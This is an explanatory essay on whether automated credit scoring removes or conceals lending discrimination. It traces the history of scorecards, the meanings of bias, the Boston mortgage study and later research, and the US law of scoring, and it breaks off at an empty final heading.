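# Does Automated Scoring Remove Human Bias or Hide It? The Evidence from Credit Scoring

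## How a lending decision becomes a score

Credit scoring ranks loan applicants by a number, the credit score, that indicates how likely each is to repay. Lenders compute the score from an applicant's recorded characteristics. American lenders use scores to decide whom to approve and what interest to charge. Before scores, they relied on judgmental lending, in which a loan officer weighs each application without a binding formula.

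People have disagreed for decades about how the switch to automated scoring affected discrimination. *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (Federal Reserve Board, 2007) describes some observers who think automation leaves less room for prejudice to affect a decision, and others who think some factors in the formulas put minorities at a disadvantage, however evenly a lender applies them. Choosing between these views requires knowing how a score is produced and what each side means by bias, because they often mean different things.

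### Lending by judgment

The best early account of judgmental lending comes from David Durand, who studied instalment loans for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. Durand (1941) wrote in *Scope and Purpose of the Study* that lenders relied on "experience and intuition" to judge applicants, and sometimes added a mechanical routine for weighing the facts. Application forms asked about age, marital status, dependants, job, address, savings and debts. The forms didn't show how loan officers used the answers, so researchers sent questionnaires to lenders, and 126 banks and 688 shops replied.

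The bankers' replies varied widely, though some of the differences were only in wording. When Durand grouped them, "moral characteristics" (past payment record, reputation, credit rating) ranked highest with an index of 162, compared with 103 for the applicant's finances and 100 for the applicant's work. Durand warned that a different grouping would give a different order.

Credit men also spoke of the three C's: character, capacity and capital. But they disagreed about what moral risk meant, as Durand noted in another chapter, *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (1941). Some meant integrity and social respectability, while others included the ability to earn a living and handle money. An officer who disliked a certain kind of applicant could therefore mark them down for character, and a supervisor would have had little to check the mark against.

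### From judgment to formula

Durand compared about 7,200 good and bad loans from 37 lenders, and some results contradicted what lenders believed. Women were better risks than men, which puzzled several credit executives, and a borrower's assets mattered more than the debts that bankers worried about. The *Summary of Findings* (1941) also included some credit-rating formulas, but Durand expected them to interest statisticians more than lenders, because only trained mathematicians could follow them.

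In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac put in $400 each and started a company in a San Francisco apartment with a borrowed computer, according to FICO's own history, *From Credit Scoring to Cloud Analytics* (2015). In 1958 they sent a proposal to the 50 biggest American lenders, and one replied, according to Rona-Tas's *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*.

Big retail chains were the first to adopt scoring, in the 1960s, because they already kept their customers' accounts on computers. Card issuers adopted it quickly after the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending. Card loans were too small to cover the cost of a long review of each applicant. By 1981 hundreds of banks and finance companies used some kind of statistical model, and the retailer Sears had about 1,800, one for each of two card plans at some 900 stores,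 according to Reichert, Cho and Wagner in *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*.

Each of those models served one lender. In the 1980s Fair Isaac and a competitor began to sell general-purpose scores, which draw on the payment histories that credit bureaus collect about most adults. A lender could now buy a score for someone it had never dealt with. Scoring came late to mortgage lending. In 1995 Freddie Mac, the federally chartered mortgage company, recommended scoring to the lenders it worked with.

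Machine learning, in which software searches large amounts of data for predictive patterns, came later still. Around 2009, the consultant Jon Hinder complained in a debate with the academic Gillian Groom that neural networks and other new methods had not replaced the standard tools of the 1980s (Hinder, Groom and colleagues, *Credit Scoring methods and applications are stuck in the 1980s*). Lenders adopted machine learning more widely in the following decade.

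### Building a scorecard

A scorecard is a table that assigns points for each of an applicant's characteristics. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off, the lowest score at which it approves an application. Software now calculates the scores, but the logic is easiest to follow on a paper scorecard.

An analyst first sorts old loans into good and bad. Durand wrote in *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) that a good loan is in theory one whose profit covers its costs, but that no lender can tell precisely when a loan stops being profitable. So analysts use rules of thumb. Willis built a scorecard for a medium-sized bank in the American midsouth, described in *Development and Interpretation of a Credit Risk Evaluation Instrument* (1988). Willis suggested counting a loan as bad after one payment more than 90 days late, two more than 60 days late or three more than 30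 days late, but noted that there seemed to be no standard definition. The bank supplied 500 good loans and 500 bad ones, and Willis kept half of them back to test the finished scorecard.

Next the analyst looks for characteristics that differ between the two piles. In a worked example, Durand compared how long borrowers had been in the same occupation, using 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank. Borrowers with less than three years made up 30 percent of the bad loans but only 22 percent of the good. Borrowers with ten years or more made up 22 percent of the bad loans and 45.5 percent of the good. Borrowers who have been in their occupation longer therefore get more points.

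How many points an answer earns depends on everything else on the scorecard. People with long careers also tend to own homes, so scoring the two facts separately would count much of the same information twice. Statistical methods deal with this by choosing the weights for all the characteristics together, so that the total scores separate good loans from bad as well as possible. Willis then turned the weights into points by multiplying each one by the ratio of good to bad loans for each possible answer. Reichert and colleagues describe cruder early scorecards, for which analysts simply picked the points.

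Here is an invented card with three characteristics and a cut-off of 90.

| Characteristic | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Own | 40 |
| Home | Rent | 20 |
| Time in job | Five years or more | 35 |
| Time in job | Less than five years | 15 |
| Missed payments | None | 45 |
| Missed payments | Any | 5 |

A renter with six years in the job and no missed payments scores 20 + 35 + 45 = 100 and passes. A renter with two years in the job and no missed payments scores 20 + 15 + 45 = 80, and the lender refuses the loan. If the lender lowered the cut-off to 80, the second renter would get the loan, and so would a homeowner with ten years in the job and a history of missed payments, who also scores 80. The lender would treat these two as equal risks, though most loan officers would probably have strongly preferred one of them.

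The bank in Willis's study also had to choose a cut-off. On the loans held back for testing, a cut-off of 170 would have let in 89 percent of the good loans and 58 percent of the bad. At 210 the figures were 67 and 25 percent, the widest gap at any cut-off, and at 250 they were 32 and 6 percent. These figures alone can't determine the right cut-off, which depends on what a bad loan costs the bank and how much business it wants. Rona-Tas also points out that the bank, not the model, sets the cut-off. Willis suggested using two, so that the bank would refuse anyone below 170, approve anyone at 240 or above, and leave everyone in between to a loan supervisor.

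Willis's sample applicant is an office worker with five years in the job, who is buying a home for a household of four and has paid off an earlier bank loan. The applicant scores exactly 240, which earns automatic approval. With a fifth person in the household, the score would fall to 230 and the application would go to the supervisor. With four people but no earlier bank loan, it would fall to 194. The card gives 60 points for having paid off a bank loan and 14 for not having done so. This is the largest gap on the card, and it favours people whom a bank has already lent to. These effects can occur even if nobody at the bank has an opinion about large families or people whom banks had turned away.

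The computer found the weights, but people made almost all the other decisions. They chose which loans to study, what counted as bad, and what the application form asked. They also chose where to draw lines within a characteristic. On the invented card, someone with four years and eleven months in the job gets 15 points, and someone with five years gets 35. Then they set the cut-off and decided whether a supervisor would handle the scores in the middle. Fitting the model is only the fourth of the seven stages Hinder lists for building one. These human decisions matter a good deal when a lender explains a refusal by pointing to the score.

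### Five meanings of bias

Arguments about scoring quickly go wrong because people use one word to mean at least five things. In the table below, a protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids lenders to discriminate on.

| Meaning of bias | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of a group | A lender refuses people out of aversion, even when their loans would have paid | The lender turns away profitable borrowers from that group |
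| Use of group averages | A lender without ill will marks an applicant down because the applicant's group repays less often on average | The group's record outweighs the applicant's own |
| Unequal treatment | A lender handles similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic | Matched applicants get different answers |
| Unequal effect | One rule for everybody refuses members of one group more often | Approval rates differ between groups |
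| Miscalibration | The same score goes with different default rates in different groups | Default records, compared score by score |

American law has names for two of these. Unequal treatment is called disparate treatment. Unequal effect is called disparate impact only when the rule also lacks a sufficient business justification, so a lender with such a justification can legally refuse one group far more often than another.

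A formula has no motives, so it cannot act on dislike, but a scorecard still consists of group averages. The renter on the invented card gets 20 points because of how other renters behaved. Rona-Tas reports that critics have long complained that scoring replaces a loan officer's judgment of an individual with a judgment of a category. Society accepts judging applicants by whether they rent, but not by their race. With a formula, lenders can decide in advance which categories count and leave out the forbidden ones.

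Even then, the effect on different groups can be unequal. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply to the lender with the invented card, and all 200 have less than five years in the job and no missed payments. In the first group 70 own their homes, and in the second 40 do. Owners score 100 and renters 80, so at a cut-off of 90 the lender approves 70 people from the first group and 40 from the second, although it applies the same rule to everyone and nobody dislikes either group. At a cut-off of 80 it approves all 200 and the gap disappears.

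That card may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that people in each group default as often as their scores indicate, or it may not be. Suppose that in the first group one in ten people defaults at a score of 80 and one in twenty at 100, while in the second group only one in twenty defaults at 80. Then the 60 refused renters in the second group were as safe as the homeowners whom the lender approved in the first. Refusing them was an error as well as an injustice, and it lost the lender money. Unequal effects from a calibrated score cost the lender nothing, so it has much less reason to look for them.

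### Removing bias and laundering it

A popular slogan for the idea that a formula might hide bias is "Machine learning is like money laundering for bias." It comes from *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave to social scientists in Berkeley on 26 June and published on his site, Idle Words. The talk never mentions lending. Cegłowski argued that mathematics made existing arrangements look inevitable, which gave programmers a way to disclaim responsibility.

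Cegłowski applied the phrase to lending three years later, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 7 May 2019. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-120*, Senator Brown asks him to explain it. Cegłowski imagined a lender who wants to lend only to women in their thirties who have no children and will not have any. The law prevents the lender from doing this directly, but a model with enough data could pick out those women without using any protected category, and then, Cegłowski said, "my hands are clean".

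The two versions differ on intent. In the 2019 version, the lender knows what it wants and uses the model as cover, which is close to what a money launderer does. In the 2016 version, nobody needs to intend the bias, because the model learns it from existing data and reproduces it in what looks like a neutral calculation. An applicant can't tell which has happened, and a definition that depended on intent would be very hard to test. It is therefore better to define bias laundering by its result. It occurs when a lender passes a biased pattern through a formula, and the pattern then looks neutral and nobody appears responsible for it.

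The claim that scoring removes bias is simpler than the claim that it hides bias. To test it, a researcher can measure one of the five kinds of bias in loan officers' decisions, then measure it again after the bank adopts a score, using comparable applicants. If the gap has closed and has not reappeared in interest rates or overrides (human decisions that reverse the score's recommendation), the score removed that bias. If the gap has only narrowed, the score removed part of it. A result for one kind of bias is little evidence about the others. A score could end unequal treatment but leave unequal effect unchanged, in which case both sides of the argument could cite accurate statistics.

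Laundering bias takes more proof. The biased pattern must survive in the formula's results, and it must be harder to detect, or to attribute to anyone, than it was under the loan officers. If only the first is true, the lender has kept its bias without hiding it, which is bad but calls for different remedies.

Rona-Tas observes that when a bank gives up its discretion to a formula, it also escapes some accountability and gains protection against discrimination lawsuits. Cegłowski told senators that nobody can look inside a machine-learning model and explain how it works. But scoring has to be compared with the loan officers' judgment that came before it, and the Federal Reserve Board described both as opaque, because developers keep their scoring models secret and loan officers' methods vary even within one firm.

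A nine-line points table like the one in Willis's study is in some ways much easier to examine than a person. Anyone who has the table can change one answer, as with the fifth member of the household, and see how the total changes. Nobody could run that experiment on the intuition of a credit man in 1941. If the lender keeps the table confidential, the applicant can't see the pattern, but a bank examiner with the power to demand the table can. The same formula can therefore make a bias look neutral to the applicant and still reveal it to the examiner.

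## The accuracy and bias of loan officers' judgment

The amount of bias that scoring could remove depends on how biased loan officers were, and lenders' potential gain from scoring depends partly on how well those officers picked borrowers. The evidence on both points is thin for such an old argument.

Some of the early bias was open. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) reports that mortgage lenders in the early 1970s often told single, divorced or widowed women to find a male relative to co-sign. Many lenders also ignored half or more of a working woman's wages, even when she was the main earner. Durand had found in 1941 that women were better risks than men, so these lenders were probably losing money. Score cards did not remove the bias. In those years they were generally forms on which loan officers graded things like reputation, sex and age, and they were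 meant to teach new staff to think like experienced ones.

### Officers against formulas

Most of the evidence that formulas predict better than people comes from outside lending. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction. According to Rona-Tas, formulas did better in up to half of them and people in at most one in seven, depending on how large a difference counts. In the rest, the two were about equal. Only five of the studies dealt with economic matters. Formulas did better in four of those, but by more than a small margin in only two.

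A formula that only matches loan officers' accuracy is still worth buying if it is cheaper, but there is only weak evidence that formulas pick borrowers much better than loan officers do. Advocates of scoring often cite a 1979 article by Chandler and Coffman, who acknowledged in it that nobody had reported a study comparing how well the two methods predict creditworthiness. Such a study would have to run both systems in parallel "under well-controlled experimental conditions". Most of the other evidence came from Fair Isaac, which sold the scores.

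Comparing loan officers with a scoring formula is hard because a bank only finds out what happened to the loans it approved. If an officer refuses someone the formula would have accepted, the bank doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. A bank could lend to everyone for a while and see who repays, but that would be expensive, and a lender known not to screen would attract different applicants.

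Some researchers instead studied overrides in which an officer approved someone the score would have refused. These loans tended to go badly. Rona-Tas finds this unconvincing because the studies compared them with the average loan. On the invented card with a cut-off of 90, an officer who approves a renter with 80 points should expect a worse result than the average customer's. The fair comparison is with applicants who scored 100, the lowest passing score on that card. The studies also ignored cases in which officers refused people with passing scores, and no one knows whether those refusals were right.

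Defenders of human judgment argued that people handle unusual cases and changing circumstances better than a fixed rule. Advocates of scoring replied that loan officers were too pessimistic because their bosses reviewed the loans that failed but never the good applicants the officers had rejected. This second argument concerns officers' incentives, regardless of their skill, and later research on bias supports it.

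### Two tests for bias

Researchers have two main ways of looking for bias in lending decisions. The first, the approval-gap test, compares approval rates between groups after controlling for risk. The researcher collects what the lender knew about each applicant, such as income, debts and payment record, and compares applicants for whom this information is the same. If their approval rates still differ by race, the researcher attributes the difference to bias.

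This test works only if the researcher has data on everything that mattered to the lender. Suppose the lender looks at savings, the researcher has no data on savings, and one group has less of them. The test will then show bias where there is none. Too many controls can cause the opposite error. If a loan officer's prejudice affects the officer's grade for an applicant's "character", controlling for that grade will hide the prejudice.

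The second method, the outcome test, goes back to the economist Gary Becker. It looks at how approved loans turned out, so it doesn't require knowing what the lender knew. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the borrowers it approves from that group should default less or earn it more than other borrowers do.

Comparing the average default rates of two groups can be misleading about whether a lender is biased. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is under 10 percent. If the approved applicants from one group have risks of 2 and 4 percent, and those from another have risks of 6 and 9 percent, the average default rates would be 3 percent and 7.5 percent. Someone comparing these averages would conclude that the lender had been harder on the first group, although it applied the same limit to both.

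Now suppose the lender does discriminate and refuses anyone in the second group whose risk is above 7 percent. It turns away the applicant at 9 percent, and the second group's average falls to 6 percent. That is still twice the first group's average, so by this test the lender still appears to favour the group it is mistreating.

Average loan outcomes can mislead because they include many borrowers who would get a loan under almost any rule. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. Bias shows among the borrowers whom the lender only just approved. If the lender applies the same limit to both groups, these borrowers' loans should turn out equally well. But ordinary loan records don't identify them, which for decades made the outcome test very hard to carry out properly.

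### The Boston mortgage study

An amendment to the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required lenders to report each applicant's race and whether the application succeeded. In the 1990 data, lenders turned down Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories, debts and loan size relative to home value. Their objection led to the best-known study of the approval gap.

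The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 additional facts about every Black and Hispanic mortgage applicant in the area and about a random sample of white applicants. The final sample had more than 700 minority applicants and 2,300 white ones. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) used these data in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* to estimate how each fact affected the probability of refusal.

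Lenders refused about 30 percent of the minority applicants and 11 percent of the white ones. Minority applicants had more debt and weaker credit histories on average, which accounted for much of the difference. But lenders would still have refused 17 percent of them if their finances and properties had matched those of the white applicants. About 6 points of the roughly 19-point gap, or nearly a third, remained associated with race.

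The bias was concentrated in doubtful cases. Minority applicants with spotless records had a 97 percent chance of approval, but fewer than 20 percent of all borrowers had such records. The companies that bought mortgages from lenders suggested limits of 28 percent of income for housing costs and 36 percent for total debt payments, and more than half of the applicants exceeded at least one. Officers could make exceptions for "compensating factors", such as a large down payment, and they seemed more willing to do so for white applicants. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending* (Bostic, 1997) re-examined the data and found significant racial differences only among marginal applicants. Bostic concluded that discrimination was not a general phenomenon, which is fair, but most applicants who depend on a loan officer's discretion are marginal.

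This kind of bias is also very hard to catch, and it can evidently look neutral even when lenders don't use a formula. Since most applications had some flaw, almost any refusal looked legitimate when an examiner opened the file. Refused minority applicants even had weaker qualifications, on average, than refused white applicants. Munnell and colleagues could see the pattern only by analyzing thousands of applications together, and they expected bank examiners to find only the most flagrant abuses.

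### The dispute over the Boston data

Critics attacked the study on several grounds. Browne and Tootell, two economists who worked on it, responded in 1995. Their account is not neutral, but they published the recalculations.

Becker, along with Brimelow and Spencer, argued that discrimination should have produced lower default rates among minority borrowers, and the study's table showed similar foreclosure rates in white and minority neighbourhoods. This argument applies the outcome test to averages, which has the flaw described above. Minority applicants in Boston were more often near the limit of acceptable risk, so a lender could hold them to a higher standard and still see similar average defaults. The foreclosure figures also covered neighbourhoods, not individual borrowers, and more than half of the minority applicants were buying in mostly white areas.

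There was also a longer dispute over errors in the data. Liebowitz treated unusual entries as mistakes, such as loans to applicants with negative net worth. Horne had notes from federal examiners who had checked some of the files, and also wanted to count some refusals as approvals, including one where the applicant had turned down the lender's counter-offer. In Browne and Tootell's model, being Black or Hispanic multiplied the odds of refusal (refusals per approval) by about 1.9. That figure did not change when they removed 184 applications with extreme values, but it fell to about 1.7 when they used Horne's corrected data.

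A more serious objection concerned a survey question about whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's own guidelines. When researchers added the answers as a control, the figure fell to about 1.6. Browne and Tootell rejected this control because lenders had answered the question after making their decisions. Some refused applicants with almost no recorded credit problems had "failed" the guidelines. The answers also depended on race and on the size of the loan relative to the home's value, which has nothing to do with credit history. They were a bad control because they largely reflected the decision itself. Still, some officers may have seen real problems in credit files that the survey's other questions missed, and nobody could rule this out without the files.

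Yezer, Phillips and Trost argued that an applicant who expects a refusal may offer a larger down payment, so the terms of the loan partly depend on the decision they are supposed to explain. Browne and Tootell doubted that this happened much, because half of recent home buyers nationally had less than about $1,000 in liquid savings, which left them little money for a larger down payment. The effect of race also remained when they replaced the size of the loan relative to the home's value with an estimate based on other facts about the applicant.

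The finding held up better than its critics expected, though it rests on about 200 refused minority applicants in one city in one year. The later journal version, *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996), was more careful, calling race's role important but "significantly diminished" once the missing variables were added. The study could not establish why officers treated borderline applicants differently by race.

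### Bias that comes from the officer's incentives

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) carries out the outcome test at the margin, using the records of a British lender of high-cost loans. Each branch assigns new applicants by blind rotation to examiners of the same nationality, who can accept or refuse an application but can't change the amount or price of the loan.

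Some examiners are stricter than others. Because they take applicants in rotation, strict and lenient examiners get similar applicants, and the extra people the lenient ones approve are the marginal borrowers needed for the outcome test. The researchers could therefore compare the profit on marginal borrowers from different groups without knowing everything the examiners had seen.

Marginal immigrant borrowers earned the lender nearly four times as much as marginal native-born borrowers, a difference of £570. Marginal older borrowers earned it more than twice as much as marginal younger ones, a difference of £347. There was no difference between men and women. The examiners were turning away immigrants and older people who would have been profitable customers.

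Dobbie and colleagues attribute this pattern to the lender's practice of evaluating examiners on short-term results, such as whether a customer defaulted on the first loan. Economists have usually taken it as a sign of prejudice or false stereotypes. When the researchers ran the same test on early default instead of long-run profit, the bias disappeared. Immigrants and older customers were more likely to default early than other customers who were just as profitable over all their later loans.

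In the researchers' model, this produces bias even when examiners have no ill will toward any group. An examiner approves an applicant if b × β × P is at least t, where P is the lender's expected long-run profit, b is the strength of the examiner's bonus, and t is what approving a loan costs the examiner. β measures how well long-run profit shows up in early results, and it can differ between groups. An applicant therefore needs an expected profit of at least t/(bβ). If β is 1 for one group and 0.5 for another, applicants in the second group need twice the expected profit to get a loan from the same examiner.

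The researchers could not publish the examiners' contract, so readers cannot check its details, and the study covers only one lender in an unusual part of the market. But the target that the lender set for examiners fits the evidence better than prejudice does, and it explains how the bias could survive competition. Bias against immigrants was about the same in London, where the lender probably had more rivals, as in smaller cities. The study attributes the whole difference in marginal profit to the examiners' decisions, and those decisions to the target. It does not divide an approval gap into shares.

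Dobbie and colleagues also ran something close to the comparison that Chandler and Coffman had found missing in 1979. They trained a machine-learning model to predict long-run profit and estimated that, if it had decided on the same applicants, the lender would have earned over 21 percent more per applicant and the bias would have disappeared. Part of the model's advantage came from its different target. The lender rewarded examiners for avoiding early default, and their decisions were very close to those of a formula designed to minimise it. That formula would have refused many of the same immigrants.

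American mortgage officers have a different incentive, to close enough loans each month. One sample contract sets a minimum of three loans or $600,000 a month. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, used confidential federal records to study how lending changes as the deadline approaches. Applications arrive evenly through the month, and the share from Black applicants stays at about 7 percent. Yet about half of all mortgages close in the last week.

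The approval rate for Black applicants was about 15 percentage points below that for white applicants in the first week and about 8 points below by the last day. The researchers controlled for credit scores, debts, the lender and the recommendation of automated underwriting, software that applies a score and fixed rules to the whole application. The unexplained gap was 2.4 points in the first week and about zero in the last. This gap shrank more for officers who had made fewer loans than most of their colleagues the month before, and at firms where weak performers tended to lose their jobs.

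The likely reason is the effort officers put into applications. In a national survey, Black borrowers more often reported that they had to refile paperwork, correct credit errors or have the property assessment revised. Fixing these problems takes an officer's time and may not work. An officer who is one loan short of a monthly quota has more reason to try near the end of the month than at the start. This can happen without any dislike of the borrower, though dislike could affect whose paperwork an officer chases.

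More lending to everyone at the end of the month would by itself narrow the gap in approval rates. In the researchers' example, a 30 percent rise in loans to both groups, with the same number of refusals, cuts the gap from 20.8 percentage points to 18.2. But a general increase would not raise the share of loans going to Black borrowers, which also rose by 5 to 7 percent in the last week.

The data are also weak because they record the day a loan closed, not the day the lender approved it. Borrowers have their own reason to close late, since it typically saves them about $460 in interest at closing. But Black borrowers did not respond to this saving more than others did, and the gap also narrowed by 2.1 points among people who were refinancing and had no move to time. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the narrowing, and probably about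 a quarter. Officers were not simply approving bad loans to meet their targets, because loans made to Black borrowers in the last week tended to perform relatively better.

An earlier version of this research, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* (2021), made a larger claim, attributing at least half of the observed approval gap from 1994 to 2018 to officers' subjective judgment. The older records lacked credit scores and debt ratios. The unexplained first-week gap is 7.7 points with only the controls available for the whole period from 1994 to 2022, and it falls to 2.4 points with the fuller controls in the later data.

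In the 2026 figures, loan officers therefore account for a modest part of the total gap. The unexplained 2.4 points are about a sixth of the raw first-week gap, and if lenders and their officers account for between half and three-quarters of those points, their share of the raw gap is about a tenth. The Boston study's estimate for 1990 was nearly a third, but the two figures measure different things. By 2018 most applications had already been through automated underwriting, and the 2026 study controls for the software's recommendation, so it counts any bias in the software as explained and the tenth includes only what people added.

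## How American law came to favour the formula

In the 1970s Congress banned open bias by loan officers, such as telling a divorced woman to find a male co-signer. The ban gave lenders a reason to replace officers' judgment with formulas, because a lender can defend a fixed table of points in court more easily than a hunch.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 took effect in October 1975 and at first covered only sex and marital status. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had urged Congress in 1973 to include race, colour, religion and national origin. It repeated the point in a letter to the White House, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *H.R. 6516* (1976), the file on the bill that added these categories. President Ford signed the bill in March 1976. It also covered age, income from public assistance and the use of consumer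 credit rights, and it gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A government lawyer in the same file expected this right to push lenders towards relevant criteria, because they would have to explain their standards.

Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote them into Regulation B. As Rohner explained in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1979), lenders could not ask an applicant's race or religion, make assumptions about childbearing, or discount part-time income. They also could not consider whether the phone was listed in the applicant's name, a test that counted against married women.

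Rona-Tas quotes an industry representative who warned at the 1974 hearings that formal rules would "freeze credit granting criteria into established molds". The representative feared that a lender with fixed criteria would in effect have to lend its own money to anyone who met them. If the lender with the invented card approved one applicant with 100 points and refused another with the same score, it would have to explain the difference. A lender that relied on an officer's overall impression rarely had to do that.

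Card issuers nevertheless took up scoring quickly after 1974. A lender with a points table could show that it had scored every applicant the same way and had not counted sex. The timing is only weak evidence that the law caused the change, because scoring also cut the cost of reviewing small loans. But the law made it riskier to rely on loan officers' judgment, since a large lender could hardly check what each officer had assumed about wives or part-time work.

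### What Regulation B requires of a scoring system

Regulation B gave scoring an official definition. An "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system evaluates applicants mechanically, from key facts about the applicant and the transaction, and it must meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
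2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts and operating costs.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

All four conditions concern prediction, so a system could meet them and still refuse one group far more often than another. A lender may also use a system developed elsewhere, provided it validates the system on its own loans once it has enough of them. This allowed lenders to use the general-purpose scores that Fair Isaac and its competitor began to sell in the 1980s.

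The definition matters mainly for age. Congress had protected older applicants, but it let lenders score age in a statistically sound system that did not count old age against anyone. Under the regulation, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the best-scoring younger group. Suppose a lender's records support 10 points for people under 30, 20 for those from 30 to 44, 30 for those from 45 to 61, and 25 for everyone older. The lender has to raise the last figure to 30, but it can leave the youngest applicants with 10. A lender can still use a system that fails any of the four conditions, but the regulation then treats the system as judgmental, and the lender can consider age only where it bears on a specific question, such as whether the applicant's income will fall at retirement before the loan ends.

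Meeting the definition permits a lender to give points for age. It does not permit points for race, religion, sex or marital status, excuse the lender from giving reasons for a refusal, or exempt it from claims about unequal effects. Rona-Tas writes that the definition made banks "litigation-proof" against discrimination claims, a common but mistaken belief. Applicants did sue over scoring systems, and the belief probably survives because they usually lost, although they lost on the evidence.

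### The effects test

Until 2026 a lender could obey every specific ban in Regulation B and still break the law because a neutral rule had unequal effects. In 1977 the Board added a footnote stating that Congress had intended an "effects test", the legal test for disparate impact, as the Supreme Court had applied it to employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school diploma and test scores, which excluded many Black workers, and could not show that these requirements were related to the jobs. Rohner thought the footnote was probably the most ominous language in the regulation for lenders.

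The test has three stages. In the invented example from earlier, the lender approved 70 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the other because its scorecard gave extra points to homeowners. A plaintiff would first use statistics to show that this standard disproportionately excludes one group. The lender would then have to justify the standard as a business necessity, for example by showing that homeowners default less often than renters with the same record.

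If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a different standard would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. For example, the lender might be able to replace home ownership with a record of paying rent or a mortgage on time, approve 68 people from the first group and 58 from the second, and lose no more money. The law would then require it to make the change. If no such alternative exists, the lender can keep its scorecard even though the gap remains.

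In practice, plaintiffs struggled to produce the opening statistics. Regulation B barred lenders from considering race in credit decisions and, outside home loans, generally kept them from recording it, so plaintiffs had no direct figures for comparing refusal rates by race.

In *Carroll v. Exxon* (1977), an unmarried woman argued that Exxon's scoring system penalised single people because it took account of dependants, whom they were less likely to have. The court found that she had not made even a preliminary case, though it faulted Exxon's explanation for refusing her credit. Another plaintiff objected that awarding points for length of employment hurt women, but dropped the suit when an analysis of the card issuer's applications showed no significant evidence of sex bias. By 1979 no private claim of this kind had succeeded. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, did act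 against Delta because its ticket-by-mail programme had the effect of restricting credit by race and age.

### The dispute over scoring, 1979 to 1982

The general rules left lenders unsure what they could put on a scorecard. The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to the Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1980) describes four disputed practices on which the Board sought advice in 1979. Two concerned income. Some lenders gave points according to how many jobs or sources of income an applicant had, and others gave no points for the amount of income from part-time work, pensions or alimony. Neither practice used sex or age directly, but women were more likely to work part-time or receive alimony, and pensions mostly went to older people.

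The other two concerned explanations. Some lenders refused people by score but gave the kind of reasons a loan officer would give. Others picked reasons from the regulation's model list of 20, even when their scorecards used characteristics that weren't on the list.

The Board's Consumer Advisory Council, which included lenders, consumers and academics, voted 13 to 3 against banning points for the number of jobs or sources of income. It preferred to let enforcement agencies examine the effects case by case. It also voted 11 to 0 to let lenders choose between a loan officer's reasons and reasons taken from the score calculation. It reached no consensus on the other two practices. So many people asked for more time to comment that the Board extended the deadline by two months.

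The Board gave its answers in 1982, and they remain in the official commentary on Regulation B. A lender may score the number of jobs an applicant holds, but not the number of sources of income such as pensions or alimony. It does not have to consider income, but if it does, it cannot automatically exclude or discount the protected kinds. The Board also rejected its council's unanimous advice on explanations and required lenders to give reasons that relate to characteristics they had actually scored.

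In 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a bill against "credit card redlining". Redlining means avoiding loans in certain neighbourhoods, usually those where many Black people live. The bill would have stopped card issuers from judging applicants by where they lived, but it did not become law.

Fair Isaac's co-founder Bill Fair told the senators that lenders should be free to use any characteristic that improved prediction, including race, ethnicity, sex and religion. Rona-Tas takes this account from an article by Noel Capon, a marketing professor and critic of scoring. Fair reasoned that more accurate scores would make loans more affordable.

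Fair's position was at least consistent, and it would sometimes have helped a protected group. Durand had found that women were better risks than men, and a scorecard that ignores sex can't give them points for it. Fair's position also exposed a gap in the case for the Act. One supporter of the 1976 bill had called lenders' generalisations about groups "fallacies", which better data would presumably disprove, but Fair was defending generalisations that were true on average. Under his rule a Black applicant with a perfect payment record could lose points because other Black borrowers had defaulted. The case against that has to rest on fairness to the individual, because Fair's rule may be more accurate.

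In 1982, Capon objected that developers chose characteristics for scorecards because they correlated with repayment in their sample, without any theory of why they should. Capon wanted lenders to prefer characteristics with a clear connection to paying debts, above all the applicant's own payment history. This would exclude ZIP codes and make refusals easier to understand, but it would also make lenders' predictions somewhat less accurate and do little for people who have never had credit.

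### ZIP codes in court

*Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980) tested one of the practices that the Senate bill would have banned. Amoco had refused its credit card to a white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta. Its scoring system weighed 38 factors, including the applicant's ZIP code. Amoco gave a low rating to areas where its earlier customers had often failed to pay.

The federal court in Georgia let her sue even though she was white, since she claimed to have lost credit because of the race of her neighbours. It also accepted that the Act allowed claims based on a practice's effects. But she lost because she had not shown that the ZIP code ratings led Amoco to reject a disproportionate number of Black applicants.

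A low ZIP code rating might have put many applicants below the cut-off or almost none, depending on their other 37 answers. To find out, the plaintiff needed the scores and race of a large number of applicants, but Amoco was not allowed to ask applicants their race. A ruling against such a plaintiff means only that she did not prove the formula unfair.

### Discretion and blame

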